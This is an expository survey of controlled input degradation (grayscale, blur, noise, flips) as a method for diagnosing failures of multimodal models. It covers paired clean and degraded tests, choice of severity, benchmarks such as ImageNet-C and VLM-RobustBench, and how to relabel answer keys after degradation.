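# Degrading inputs on purpose to study how multimodal models fail

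## What it means to degrade an input on purpose

Controlled degradation tests a machine-learning model by removing or spoiling part of its input in a specified, repeatable way while keeping everything else fixed. For example, a researcher might remove the colour from a photograph or cut off the data from one of a robot's sensors. Because the researcher knows what changed, the cause of an error is easier to identify than in ordinary use, where it is seldom obvious. Much of the work concerns multimodal models, which take more than one kind of input, such as images and text, or camera and laser-scanner data.

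Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, asked a model called NLX-GPT what season a photograph showed. The model answered "summer" when the photograph was in colour, and its explanation mentioned green grass and trees casting shadows. It answered "fall" when the same photograph was in grayscale, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although the image no longer contained any green. Sieker and colleagues think such models guess colours from the question or the general context, and trees are usually green.

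NLX-GPT is a vision-language model (VLM), a multimodal model that takes images and text and answers in text. It pairs an image encoder with a distilled version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so its mistake should not be taken as typical of 2026 models, but the example shows how this kind of test is set up. The colour photograph is the clean input, meaning the input before it is degraded. "Fall" is an induced error, meaning a wrong answer that the degradation causes and that the model does not give on the clean input.

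Sieker and colleagues fine-tuned their models on colour images and removed the colour only at test time. They compare this to a camera that breaks after training. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, write it as $p_{tr}(x \mid y) \neq p_{te}(x \mid y)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the right answer, and the subscripts stand for training and test. In the season example, photographs with the answer "summer" have colour in training but not in the test.

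### The paired design

Researchers test the model on each item twice, once clean and once degraded, and ask the same question both times. If only one factor differs and the answer changes, they can attribute the change to that factor. Without the clean run, a wrong answer about a grey photograph would prove little, because the model might have failed on the colour version too.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, describe deliberate degradation for multiple-choice questions. Each item consists of an image $I$, a question, a list of options and a right answer. The degraded item replaces $I$ with $T_{d,\ell}(I)$, where $d$ is the type of degradation and $\ell$ is its severity, usually one of three or five ordered levels. The wording of the question, the options and their order stay the same. Sui and colleagues apply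 one type of degradation at a time. They concede that mixed or naturally occurring degradation may be closer to real use, but it mixes together several visual factors, so nobody can tell which one changed the answer.

Given the original and degraded versions of an input, a model may be right both times, be wrong both times, go from right to wrong (the induced error), or go from wrong to right. Changes from wrong to right are common enough to matter, as Sui and colleagues found that mild degradation sometimes raises accuracy. Overall accuracy can therefore stay steady even when individual answers change in both directions.

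The match between clean and degraded inputs is looser in robot experiments. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They ran the tests in simulation and matched each degraded attempt to a clean one with the same task, random seed, goal and check for success. The two attempts start the same way, but once the robot moves differently, its camera delivers different images. Chen and colleagues count these later differences as part of the degradation's effect. Their design can attribute a failed task to the degradation, but it cannot by itself identify the movement at which the attempt went wrong.

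Attributing a changed answer to a changed input rests on several assumptions. The most obvious is that only one factor changed, which can fail in small ways. For example, ImageNet-C, a widely used set of degraded photographs, comes as lightly compressed JPEG files. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that an image with added noise therefore also has slight compression damage. The right answer must also still be right after the change, which must be checked separately.

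The test must also be repeatable. If a model samples its answers at random, two runs on the same clean photograph can disagree, and in a study with one run per condition, that disagreement would look like an effect of the degradation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) fixes a random seed for each image, so the same image and severity always yield the same degraded picture, but the model's answer can still vary.

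The hardest assumption to defend is that the degradation only removed information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled the result "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Across many images, the classifier's labels soon changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant regions first, and with a quarter of the image covered, the labels were largely unrelated to the picture. A vision transformer, a different type of classifier, can leave the missing patches out of its input instead of receiving black squares. Its labels mostly stayed the same or changed to related ones. The black squares therefore caused errors in addition to any caused by the information they hid.

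*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that degrading an input may change the output because the model was not trained on such data. One remedy is to retrain the model on degraded inputs. In the paper's retraining experiment on a set of small images, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed for three of the methods of choosing which pixels to remove. Retraining shows how much usable information is left in the image, but it cannot explain why the original model failed, because the retrained model is a different one.

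The same doubt applies to the season example. NLX-GPT may have answered "fall" because the green was missing, or because a grey photograph is an unusual input for a model fine-tuned on colour images. The pair shows that removing the colour caused the error, but not which explanation is correct. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the study.

### Three purposes, three designs

Some researchers want errors of known cause in order to study something else, such as how users judge a system, whether its explanations are honest, or whether a monitor detects a fault. Sieker and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether people can tell that a system has lost its ability to recognise colours. They kept only items that the model answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grayscale, a rule known as the right-to-wrong filter. The filter yields errors that can be traced to the loss of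 colour, but the items can't be used to estimate how often grayscale causes errors, because they were all selected for failure. The degradation in such a study need not be common in practice, but it should damage one ability that participants can recognise and name.

Measuring robustness calls for nearly the opposite approach. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, call a model robust if interventions on its input change its output by no more than a given tolerance. To estimate this, a study needs items that nobody picked because models failed on them, and a range of degradations like those the model will meet in use. Saxena and colleagues tested eleven VLMs on 49 kinds of image change in 133 settings, and sampled questions to keep the balance of categories in the original question sets. The result is a rate, as when Chen and colleagues found that their seven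 VLAs completed 79 to 97% of tasks on clean inputs and 40 to 63% averaged over all their perturbations. For measuring robustness, it matters less whether a model failed because it lacked information or because the input looked strange, provided that the input would look equally strange in use.

The remaining purpose is to find out which information a model relies on, and realism matters little for this. The simplest method is to withhold the image. The answers the model then gives, using only the question and general knowledge, are its language prior, and their accuracy is the no-image baseline. Saxena and colleagues subtract that baseline from accuracy on clean images and call the difference visual gain. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM, scored 90.2% on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, with a visual gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder, university-style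 questions with ten options each, it scored 35.2% with a gain of only 11.4 points. It therefore got about 24% of the MMMU-Pro questions right without any image, which is about two-thirds of its full score. A researcher who blurred the MMMU-Pro images and saw a small drop in accuracy would learn little about the model's visual ability.

A small drop in performance can be misread in robot studies too. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that changes to the written instruction caused the second-smallest average loss of performance among the perturbations it covers, 25.3 points, and infers that the models rely on language less than expected. That may be right, but a reworded instruction still carries the same message, so a model that uses every word of it could perform just as well. Chen and colleagues also tested a harsher change, which mixed competing content into the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one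 of their VLAs, kept roughly two-thirds of its clean success under the other language changes but only 0.4% under this one. Chen and colleagues suggest examining instruction formatting, attention and training coverage as possible reasons, but whatever the cause, the text clearly affected what that robot did. To test whether a model relies on a channel, a study has to destroy or contradict the information in that channel, and then rule out that the input's unfamiliarity alone caused the drop.

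### Adversarial attacks and naturally shifted data

An adversarial attack also changes an input on purpose, but the attacker searches for the change that does the most harm to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right],$$

the probability that classifier $f$ still gives the right answer $y$ after a corruption $c$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. ($D$ is the distribution from which the test items come.) Adversarial robustness is

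$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

the same probability under the worst change $\delta$ that fits within a small size limit $b$. One is an average and the other a minimum, and a good value for the average guarantees nothing about the minimum. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack.

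Authors sometimes describe controlled degradations as adversarial. Verma, Saeidi and colleagues do this with ordinary noise and blur in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations*, although they did not search for changes that would fool a model. In their opening illustration, a model correctly says that there is a fork on a plate, then denies it when the image is given a zoom blur. The blur is a controlled degradation in the sense used here. Their changes to the text are different. For example, when they extend the question to ask whether there is a fork on the plate and also a beer in the image, the right answer changes from yes to no, so the model faces a new question rather than a degraded copy of the old one.

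*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic when it involves modifying existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural when the dataset relies only on unmodified images. One of the paper's natural examples is ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Its photographs have no clean versions to compare them with, so if a classifier does worse on them, the object, the background and the light may all have contributed. The paper's closest equivalent to pairs is neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, but no one has specified what differs between those frames.

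Natural degradation is damage that occurs when a device captures or transmits an input, whereas software adds synthetic degradation afterwards. Natural degradation is a narrower term than natural shift, which can include undamaged inputs, such as a sharp photograph from an unfamiliar dataset.

### From ImageNet-C to robots

Speech recognition researchers had test sets of noisy audio by 2000, as Hendrycks and Dietterich note in the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark of degraded inputs. ImageNet-C gave image classification a common template in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five severities, to the same validation photographs, for a total of 75 settings. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how models handle unfamiliar damage.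 ImageNet-C covers only one kind of input, images, and one task, naming the object in a picture.

Qiu and colleagues applied the template to models that handle both images and text. Their 2022 benchmark has 17 image perturbations, most of them from ImageNet-C, and 16 text perturbations, from typing errors to changes of style. Counting each severity level separately gives 85 image settings and 60 text settings. The revised study covers twelve models on five tasks, including captioning and text-to-image generation. The models were more sensitive to perturbed images than to perturbed text.

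Work on VLMs in 2025 and 2026 has kept much of the 2019 design. Sui and colleagues use 19 corruption types at five severities. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses 20 in the style of ImageNet-C. One of them removes the image completely, which fits poorly with the paper's stated aim of preserving the meaning of the task. Saxena and colleagues reuse the older corruption types but choose new severities for VLMs, and add types that the 2019 set lacks, such as watermarks and overlaid text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, with 14 corruptions across seven question sets, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

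The consequences are more drastic for robots, because a damaged image can spoil a whole sequence of movements. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) reports success rates falling from 90% to as low as 2% under faults such as electronic noise, dead pixels and dirt on the lens. Brandt and colleagues applied the same approach to streams of sensor readings, testing ten kinds of sensor failure on one channel at a time. Chen and colleagues cover the most stages between sensor and movement. Of their 22 perturbations, 17 alter the images, the instruction or the readings of the robot's own position that the model receives. The other five delay, drop or distort commands after the model has issued them, or change the scene itself, so they are not controlled degradation of an input.

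## Choosing the degradation and its strength

A good degradation removes the evidence in the image that the visual ability under study depends on, and little else. For example, if a researcher wants to know what happens when a model cannot see colour, the objects in the picture should stay as easy to recognise as before.

### Removing colour

A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Grayscale conversion usually combines them into one brightness value,

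$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

where the weights roughly follow the sensitivity of the human eye, which is highest for green and lowest for blue. Most vision models expect three channels, so the software copies $Y$ into all three. The image keeps its size and format and loses only the differences between the channels.

In a weighted grayscale conversion, pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes 0.299 × 255, or about 76. A medium green, (0, 130, 0), becomes 0.587 × 130, which is also about 76. Both pixels end up as (76, 76, 76), so a model cannot distinguish them from the pixel alone. A plain average of the three channels keeps them distinct, giving 85 for the red and 43 for the green, so a study should state which formula it used.

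Converting a photograph to grayscale removes its colour but largely preserves its brightness, shape and texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared degraded photographs with the originals on two measures of texture and two of shape, where 1 means no change. Grayscale left all four at 0.994 or higher. Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, reduced the texture measures to 0.30 and 0.39 and the shape measures to 0.57 and 0.79.

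Those figures are averages, and single images can behave differently. A red berry on a green leaf of the same brightness loses its outline as well as its colour in grayscale, because only colour separated the two. A model can also guess a colour from the shapes and surroundings that grayscale leaves, as NLX-GPT may have done with its green trees.

Grayscale conversion removes all colour, but colour can also be reduced in steps. Saxena and colleagues include a separate saturation setting that keeps 50%, 10% or none of the colour.

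Colour is easy to isolate because a formula can change each pixel separately, without any knowledge of what the picture shows. Size and position are harder to isolate because they are properties of objects. To make a dog smaller, software has to find the dog, redraw it with fewer pixels and fill the gap around it with background that the camera never recorded. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, varied the position, size, orientation and surroundings of objects in this way, using ordinary image processing and inpainting models, which generate missing parts of a picture. Across 21 VLMs, they found that reliability fell steadily as objects shrank, then levelled off below a critical size. Smaller objects also show less detail, so the result does not separate the effect of size from that of lost detail.

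A common way to degrade an image's layout is to cut the image into a grid of squares and shuffle them. This breaks up shapes, but it also mixes pieces of object and background and creates new edges where the squares meet. Jiang and colleagues rejected it for these reasons and instead used grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly.

### Operations that remove several things at once

Most familiar degradations damage more than one kind of evidence. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects on 800 photographs before choosing their degradations. Their scores combine the same kinds of texture and shape measures, and 1 again means no loss.

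| Operation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Non-local means denoising | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Rotating squares (6 × 6 grid) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Shuffling squares (6 × 6 grid) | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The first five all smooth the image, but they differ widely in what they remove. Burgert and colleagues preferred the bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour and mostly stops at edges, because it removed about half the texture and kept most of the shape. The two scores of 1.00 need some caution because shuffling leaves the inside of each square untouched but creates artificial edges between squares. The measures don't capture these edges, and a model may well react to them.

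Failures under noise, compression and occlusion are even harder to attribute to the loss of one ability. Noise covers fine texture and small print with random detail while leaving large shapes visible. Strong JPEG compression discards fine detail, usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, and can add visible block edges. A black rectangle removes colour, texture and shape from one region and adds a dark object there. These degradations are reasonable choices for a robustness study, since cameras, networks and dirty lenses produce something like them, but poor choices for a study that has to identify which ability the model lost.

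Some changes, such as moving an object from a table to a lawn, can't be made with a simple pixel operation. Researchers can generate new pictures instead, but a generator may change more than they asked for. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested how well a ResNet-50 classifier recognised plates in grass. They first prompted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and the classifier got 2% of the results right. The grass may not have been the only cause, because the generated plates were almost all empty, while plates in ImageNet, the photograph collection that the classifier learned from, usually have food on them.

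To correct this, Vendrow and colleagues taught the generator a new "word" for each ImageNet category, fitted to ImageNet's own photographs of that category. With plates generated this way, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when they added grass, but to 6% when they asked for empty plates. They then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and the results also suggested that the missing food caused the drop in accuracy.

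Stable Diffusion drew empty plates even for the plain prompt "a photo of a plate", so a test on generated plates without grass would have exposed the problem. Generators have improved since 2023, but anyone who uses generated images should still run that control with the same generator. The Stable Diffusion pictures also had no clean versions, so the comparison only worked between groups.

### Setting severity levels

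After choosing the operation, the researcher has to decide how strong to make it. Most benchmarks define severity levels by a few values of a parameter, such as the width of a blur. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025) introduces MLLM-IC, a benchmark with 40 types of corruption and five severity levels. If the parameter has a fixed range, the benchmark splits that range into five. If it has no upper limit, as with the width of a blur, the top level is the strongest at which people can still recognise the image, and the other levels divide the range below it.

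Both rules are easy to follow and repeat, but neither makes the levels equal in effect. Five equal steps in blur width may not reduce a model's accuracy by equal amounts. "Recognisable" is also a loose standard, because people can recognise a street long after its sign has become unreadable, and the question may be about the sign.

The chosen range can change which degradations look harmful. On a reduced version of MLLM-IC, eleven models averaged 65.0% on clean images, 56.2% under compression and 63.2% under colour changes, which makes compression one of the most harmful categories. Saxena and colleagues found that JPEG compression, even at their highest severity, lowered the MMBench scores of the Qwen3-VL models by only 0.3 points and those of the InternVL3.5 models by 0.6. The two benchmarks tested different models, but the compression settings may matter as much. Saxena and colleagues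 stopped at a JPEG quality of 20, and a rule that divides the whole fixed range of JPEG quality would probably go lower.

Burgert and colleagues' results give a clearer case, because the model and the operation stay the same. Their standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its clean accuracy when they shuffled the image in a 3 × 3 grid and 28% when they used a 6 × 6 grid. It kept 80% when they smoothed the texture with a bilateral filter. A researcher who used only the 3 × 3 grid would think shape and texture were about equally important to this classifier, while one who used only the 6 × 6 grid would think shape was far more important. Burgert and colleagues interpret the 3 × 3 grid as a test of the overall outline and the 6 × 6 grid as a test of the shape of parts, and conclude that such classifiers depend mainly on the shape of parts.

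Jiang and colleagues object that a shuffle and a blur have no common unit of strength, so the larger loss may only mean that one operation destroyed more. They propose a scale for comparing them. It describes every image by a fixed set of handcrafted features, independent of the models under test, and computes $J$, the ratio of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The Semantic Degradation Index is then

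$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{degraded}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before, and higher values mean that the operation has made them harder to separate. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks tested (the family that includes ResNet-50) lost more accuracy from blur than from grid distortion. This suggests that they rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

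I don't think the dispute is settled, because Jiang and colleagues changed the operations as well as matching their strength, and the index depends on features that a network may not use. But their objection holds for any study that compares two degradations, since "severity 3" of one operation is not equivalent to "severity 3" of another.

### What VLM-RobustBench found

VLM-RobustBench, the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues, tests severity labels on recent VLMs. Its eleven models come from four open-weight families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) and have 4 to 30 billion parameters. The main results are averages over nine of them. The other two, Qwen models that reason at length before answering, are reported separately. Of the 49 operations, 42 come in low, mid and high severity and seven are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. In every setting, each model answered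 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, about a fifth of each set. The nine main models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect their scores.

The severity label was a poor predictor of how much a degradation lowered scores. On MMBench, low-severity glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points. High-severity darkening, which leaves the picture at a tenth of its original brightness, lowered them by only 1.6. The paper's darkening figures are hard to reconcile, because a separate breakdown gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models, compared with the average of 1.6. Even by the larger figure, darkening did less damage than low-severity glass blur, which lowered those same models' scores by 7.0 points.

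Among the on-off operations, grayscale lowered scores by 3.2 points on MMBench and 0.4 on MMMU-Pro. Colour inversion, which turns a photograph into its negative, lowered them by 10.1 and 1.4. Part of the loss from inversion may come from questions whose right answer changed along with the colours. The grayscale losses are averaged over all questions, most of which need no colour, so they are a poor measure of how badly grayscale damages colour recognition.

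The largest losses came from upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. At high severity, it lowered MMBench scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. This is odd because enlarging a picture does not by itself remove anything. Saxena and colleagues specify the operation only by its scale factor, which is 6 at high severity. If the software then cropped the enlarged image to its original size, most of the scene would be gone. Otherwise, the models have a striking weakness. Checking the output images before building on this result would show whether they were cropped.

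#### Does more severity mean more errors?

Saxena and colleagues also checked whether each operation did more harm as its severity rose. For every model and operation, they recorded a violation if the accuracy loss was larger at low than at mid severity, or larger at mid than at high. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and loss, where 1 means the two always rise together, was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

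For comparison, three unequal losses in random order would violate the rule 83% of the time. Severity therefore predicts harm, well on MMBench and weakly on MMMU-Pro. Losses above 10 points on MMBench also became more common with severity, rising from 2 of 378 combinations of model and operation at low severity to 9 at mid and 38 at high.

Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour, because neither the images nor the answers vary between runs. This rules out chance variation between runs, but the results could still depend on which questions were chosen. One MMBench question is worth 0.12 points in this sample and one MMMU-Pro question 0.19, so a single question can turn an ordered series into a violation. Many of the violations could be this small, since about 80% of the low-severity combinations on MMBench lower the score by at most one point.

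Glass blur is different because its reversal is large and appears in several model families. The InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at mid and 7.1 at high. Glass blur usually moves neighbouring pixels around and also smooths the image, but the only parameter Saxena and colleagues list is the amount of smoothing. Perhaps stronger smoothing hides some of the scrambling, which would mean the severity setting controls the less harmful of the two effects, but nobody has tested this.

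Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that spatial changes do so much damage because of how most VLMs process images. These models cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Glass blur, stretching and resampling alter the arrangement of pixels inside a patch, so the patch may no longer resemble anything the model learned, whereas darkening or compression keeps the arrangement intact. This fits many of their results, but they did not test it by changing the patches or the encoder. It also doesn't explain why colour inversion and solarising are among the more harmful operations, since neither moves any pixels. Solarising, which inverts only the brightest parts of the image, lowered MMBench scores by 5.6 points at low severity.

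### When degradation raises accuracy

Sui and colleagues found that mild degradation sometimes raises accuracy. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They applied noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images in several question sets and found that some models did better on the degraded images. They call this the visual quality paradox.

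The clearest example of degradation raising a score is LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an early open VLM, on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. It scored 23.3% on clean images and between 24.1% and 24.8% under the five degradations, an average gain of 1.08 points. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image, the same degradations lowered its score by 1 to 5 points. Across five degradations and seven scores, the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse in 34 cases and the same in one.

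Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation can remove distracting detail and push the model towards the relevant part of the image. They found that LLaVA-v1.5's attention over pictures from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, generally became more concentrated as the degradation increased. They also decoded the model's intermediate layers for a picture of a germinating plant. One position in the image produced the word "plants" when noise was added, but unrelated words when the picture was clean. They also raise the possibility that image quality as people judge it does not match the features that models use.

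The evidence for these explanations is weak. The decoded plant is a single example, and concentrated attention can accompany wrong answers as easily as right ones. The gains are small, and Xing and colleagues report no significance test for them. Some of the paper's other numbers look wrong. For two Phi models, every score under fog is identical to the clean score, which suggests that the models never received the foggy images.

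Saxena and colleagues saw average gains of less than half a point. They list noise, a mild regularising effect and quirks of the dataset as possible causes and draw no strong conclusion. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored higher than its clean result in 74% of the 133 settings on MMMU-Pro. This is weak support for the paradox, because seeing the images added only 7.1 points to the model's accuracy there, so it had little accuracy to lose when they were degraded. All 133 comparisons also share one clean score. If the model happened to miss a few borderline questions in that run, nearly every degradation would look like an improvement.

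Small gains like these are best treated as chance until they reappear on new questions. They still matter for choosing a severity, because a degradation that only moves accuracy up or down by a point has not disabled anything.

### A pilot for choosing the severity

Neither the severity label nor the look of the image predicts how much a degradation will hurt a model's performance, so a study should choose the severity by measuring how a model responds, which takes only a small pilot.

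1. Write two questions for each pilot image, one that needs the target ability and one that does not. For colour, these might be "What colour is the car?" and "How many cars are there?" Use about 200 images, and keep them out of the main study.

2. Run the model on the clean images and again with no image. The two scores for the target questions show how far accuracy can be expected to fall.

3. Estimate how much the answers change for no good reason. If the model samples its answers, repeat the clean run. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, make a trivial change instead, such as saving the image again at very high quality.

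4. Run six to eight strengths, including some that are barely visible. Three levels are too few to reveal a reversal like that of glass blur. Look at a sample of the output at every strength, to catch cropping and other accidents.

5. Plot the accuracy on both kinds of question against the strength. To disable one ability, choose a strength at which the target questions have fallen clearly and the control questions have barely moved. If no strength does this, change the operation. To measure robustness, choose levels that cover the range between the clean and no-image scores, and include the strengths expected in use.

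6. Repeat the chosen levels on a model from another family. High-severity shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, cost Gemma 3 12.9 points on MMBench and the Qwen3-VL models 5.1, so a level that suits one family may be far too strong or too weak for another. Then fix the levels before the main study begins.

Two hundred images give only a rough estimate of how much a degradation level lowers accuracy. If 20% of the target answers go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, the net loss is 16 points, with a standard error of about 3.3. The true loss could plausibly be between 10 and 22 points. That is precise enough to tell a useful level from a useless one, but not to choose between two neighbouring levels.

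Choosing the strength by how a model responds also limits what the study can later compare. If a researcher picks the strength at which model A fails and then finds that model B does better, the comparison is biased against A. A study that ranks models should set its levels using a model outside the ranking, or report each model's full curve of performance against strength.

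## Checking what the right answer is after the degradation

Degrading an input can change the right answer to a question. If the researcher keeps the old answer key, correct replies count as errors and lucky guesses count as correct. This is the most common way these studies produce invalid results, and it is easy to miss because the accuracy figures look normal.

Suppose a photograph shows a blue bike, the question is "What colour is the bike?" and the key says "blue". Once the photograph is in grayscale, the right answer depends on how the question is read. If it is about the picture, the answer is "gray". If it is about the real bike, the answer is "cannot tell", since many colours turn into the same gray, unless the model can learn the colour some other way, for example from a caption, in which case the answer is still "blue". This ambiguity didn't matter with the colour photograph because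 the answer was "blue" on either reading.

Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 3,000 images and about 16,000 questions for *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, using 14 corruptions at five severities. They left out their grayscale results because they had not relabelled the images. Under the original labels, a model that answered "blue" about a gray picture of a blue bike would have been marked correct. ViLT, one of the six models, did name colours in grayscale pictures, and Ishmam and colleagues suggest that it links colours to shapes.

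The original answer key can be badly misleading after the degradation. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs converted to grayscale, 60 show an object that had its usual colour in the original. Under the original key, a model that always names the usual colour scores 60%, while a model that always replies "cannot tell" scores zero, although only the second model's answer is right for the grayscale pictures.

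Some of the corruptions that Ishmam and colleagues kept raise the same doubt. Under changes of saturation, accuracy on "What color is" questions was 59.7%, the second lowest of the 14 corruptions, while accuracy on "How many" questions was the second highest. A researcher studying colour recognition would want this pattern, but a strong change of saturation can turn pink into red or leave an object almost gray, so part of the loss may come from an answer key that no longer fits the image. Ishmam and colleagues' examples of ViLT's mistakes include "gray" for a blue sky and "cloudy" for sunny weather, but they do not state which corruption was applied in each case. If it was artificial snow, both answers may be fair descriptions of the image the model received.

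### Three cases

After a degradation, the right answer may stay the same, change, or no longer exist.

| Case | Degradation | Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Grayscale | How many bikes are there? | Two | Two |
| Changed | Left-right flip | Which side of the tree is the bike on? | Left | Right |
| Unanswerable | Strong blur | What does the sign say? | Exit | Cannot tell |

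Whether the right answer changes depends on the question as well as the degradation. A blur that makes a sign unreadable doesn't change the answer to "Is there a sign?" *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) accounts for this task by task when training image models. It normally flips and crops the training images at random, but it doesn't flip them when the label is an orientation or a location, and it doesn't crop them when the label is a distance or a number of objects, since a crop can cut an object out of the picture.

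A test can also change the right answer on purpose. *VisualFLIP* (2026) builds artificial pictures from a list of objects, positions and values, and a program computes the answer from that list. Changing one fact that the answer depends on produces a new picture and a new answer. The test measures how often a model still gives its old answer. Ordinary photographs come without such a list, so people have to check what the right answer is.

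In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) used an answer key that covers all three cases. They asked models which number a person with a given type of colour vision would see on Ishihara plates, patterns of coloured dots that test people for colour-vision deficiency. On one plate, everyone reads 12. On another, people with normal vision read 8 and people with red-green deficiencies usually read 3. Some plates show no number to people with certain types of colour vision, and they excluded those plates from the scores for those types.

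One color-vision study keeps the picture the same and changes the imagined viewer, but it still needs a separate answer key for each type of vision. GPT-4o read 90.5% of the plates correctly for normal vision, and no model exceeded 24% for either type of red-green deficiency. Most models often repeated the number that people with normal vision see, so using that number as the only key would have marked those answers correct even though the models had ignored the instruction.

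Unanswerable questions also limit the score that any model can reach. If a blur makes 10% of the questions unanswerable, a model that reads the remaining pictures perfectly and never guesses still loses 10 points under the original answer key. Better vision can't recover those points, so losing them should not count as a lack of robustness. Whether the model admits that it cannot tell is also worth measuring, but needs a separate score.

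### A relabelling procedure

Ishmam and colleagues call manual relabelling accurate but costly and impractical. That is fair for their whole benchmark, which has 1.12 million combinations of 16,000 questions, 14 corruptions and five severities. But a person doesn't need to check most of these, because a rule can pick out the questions whose right answer may have changed, and researchers can test the rule on a sample.

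1. Decide what each question is about. Replace "What colour is the bike?" with "What colour does the bike appear in this picture?" or "What colour is the real bike?" If "cannot tell" is an allowed reply, allow it for the clean image as well, so that the two versions of the question stay identical.

2. For each degradation, write down the kinds of question that depend on what it changes. For grayscale, these include questions about colour and also about ripeness, traffic lights and team shirts. Flag every such question, and add a random sample of the rest.

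3. Have two people answer the flagged and sampled questions from the degraded image alone. They should not see the clean image or the old key, because anyone who has seen the blue bike knows that it is blue. Start with the strongest severity. If a question is still answerable there with the same answer, a few spot checks at the weaker levels should be enough.

4. Compare their answers with the old key. If both agree with it, keep it. If both give the same new answer, change the key, and if both say "cannot tell", mark the question as unanswerable. If they disagree, ask a third person, and drop the question if the wording turns out to be the cause.

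5. Use the random sample to check the rule. If none of 200 unflagged questions needed a new answer, the true share is probably below 1.5%. If several did, widen the rule and repeat the check.

6. Fix the key before looking at any model's answers, and report accuracy separately for the three cases.

The random check covers 200 unflagged questions for each of the 14 corruptions, for a total of 2,800 questions and 5,600 human answers. The flagged questions are checked as well, though for a large benchmark a sample of them is enough if the results include only the questions that people checked.

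### Flips and stale labels

Flips remove nothing from the picture, but they can change the right answer because they reverse directions. A left-right flip moves the bike to the other side of the tree, and an upside-down flip puts the lamp below the table. Flips also mirror any writing in the picture. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) warns that flips are unsafe for images of digits or text, and that large rotations are too, because they can turn a 6 into a 9.

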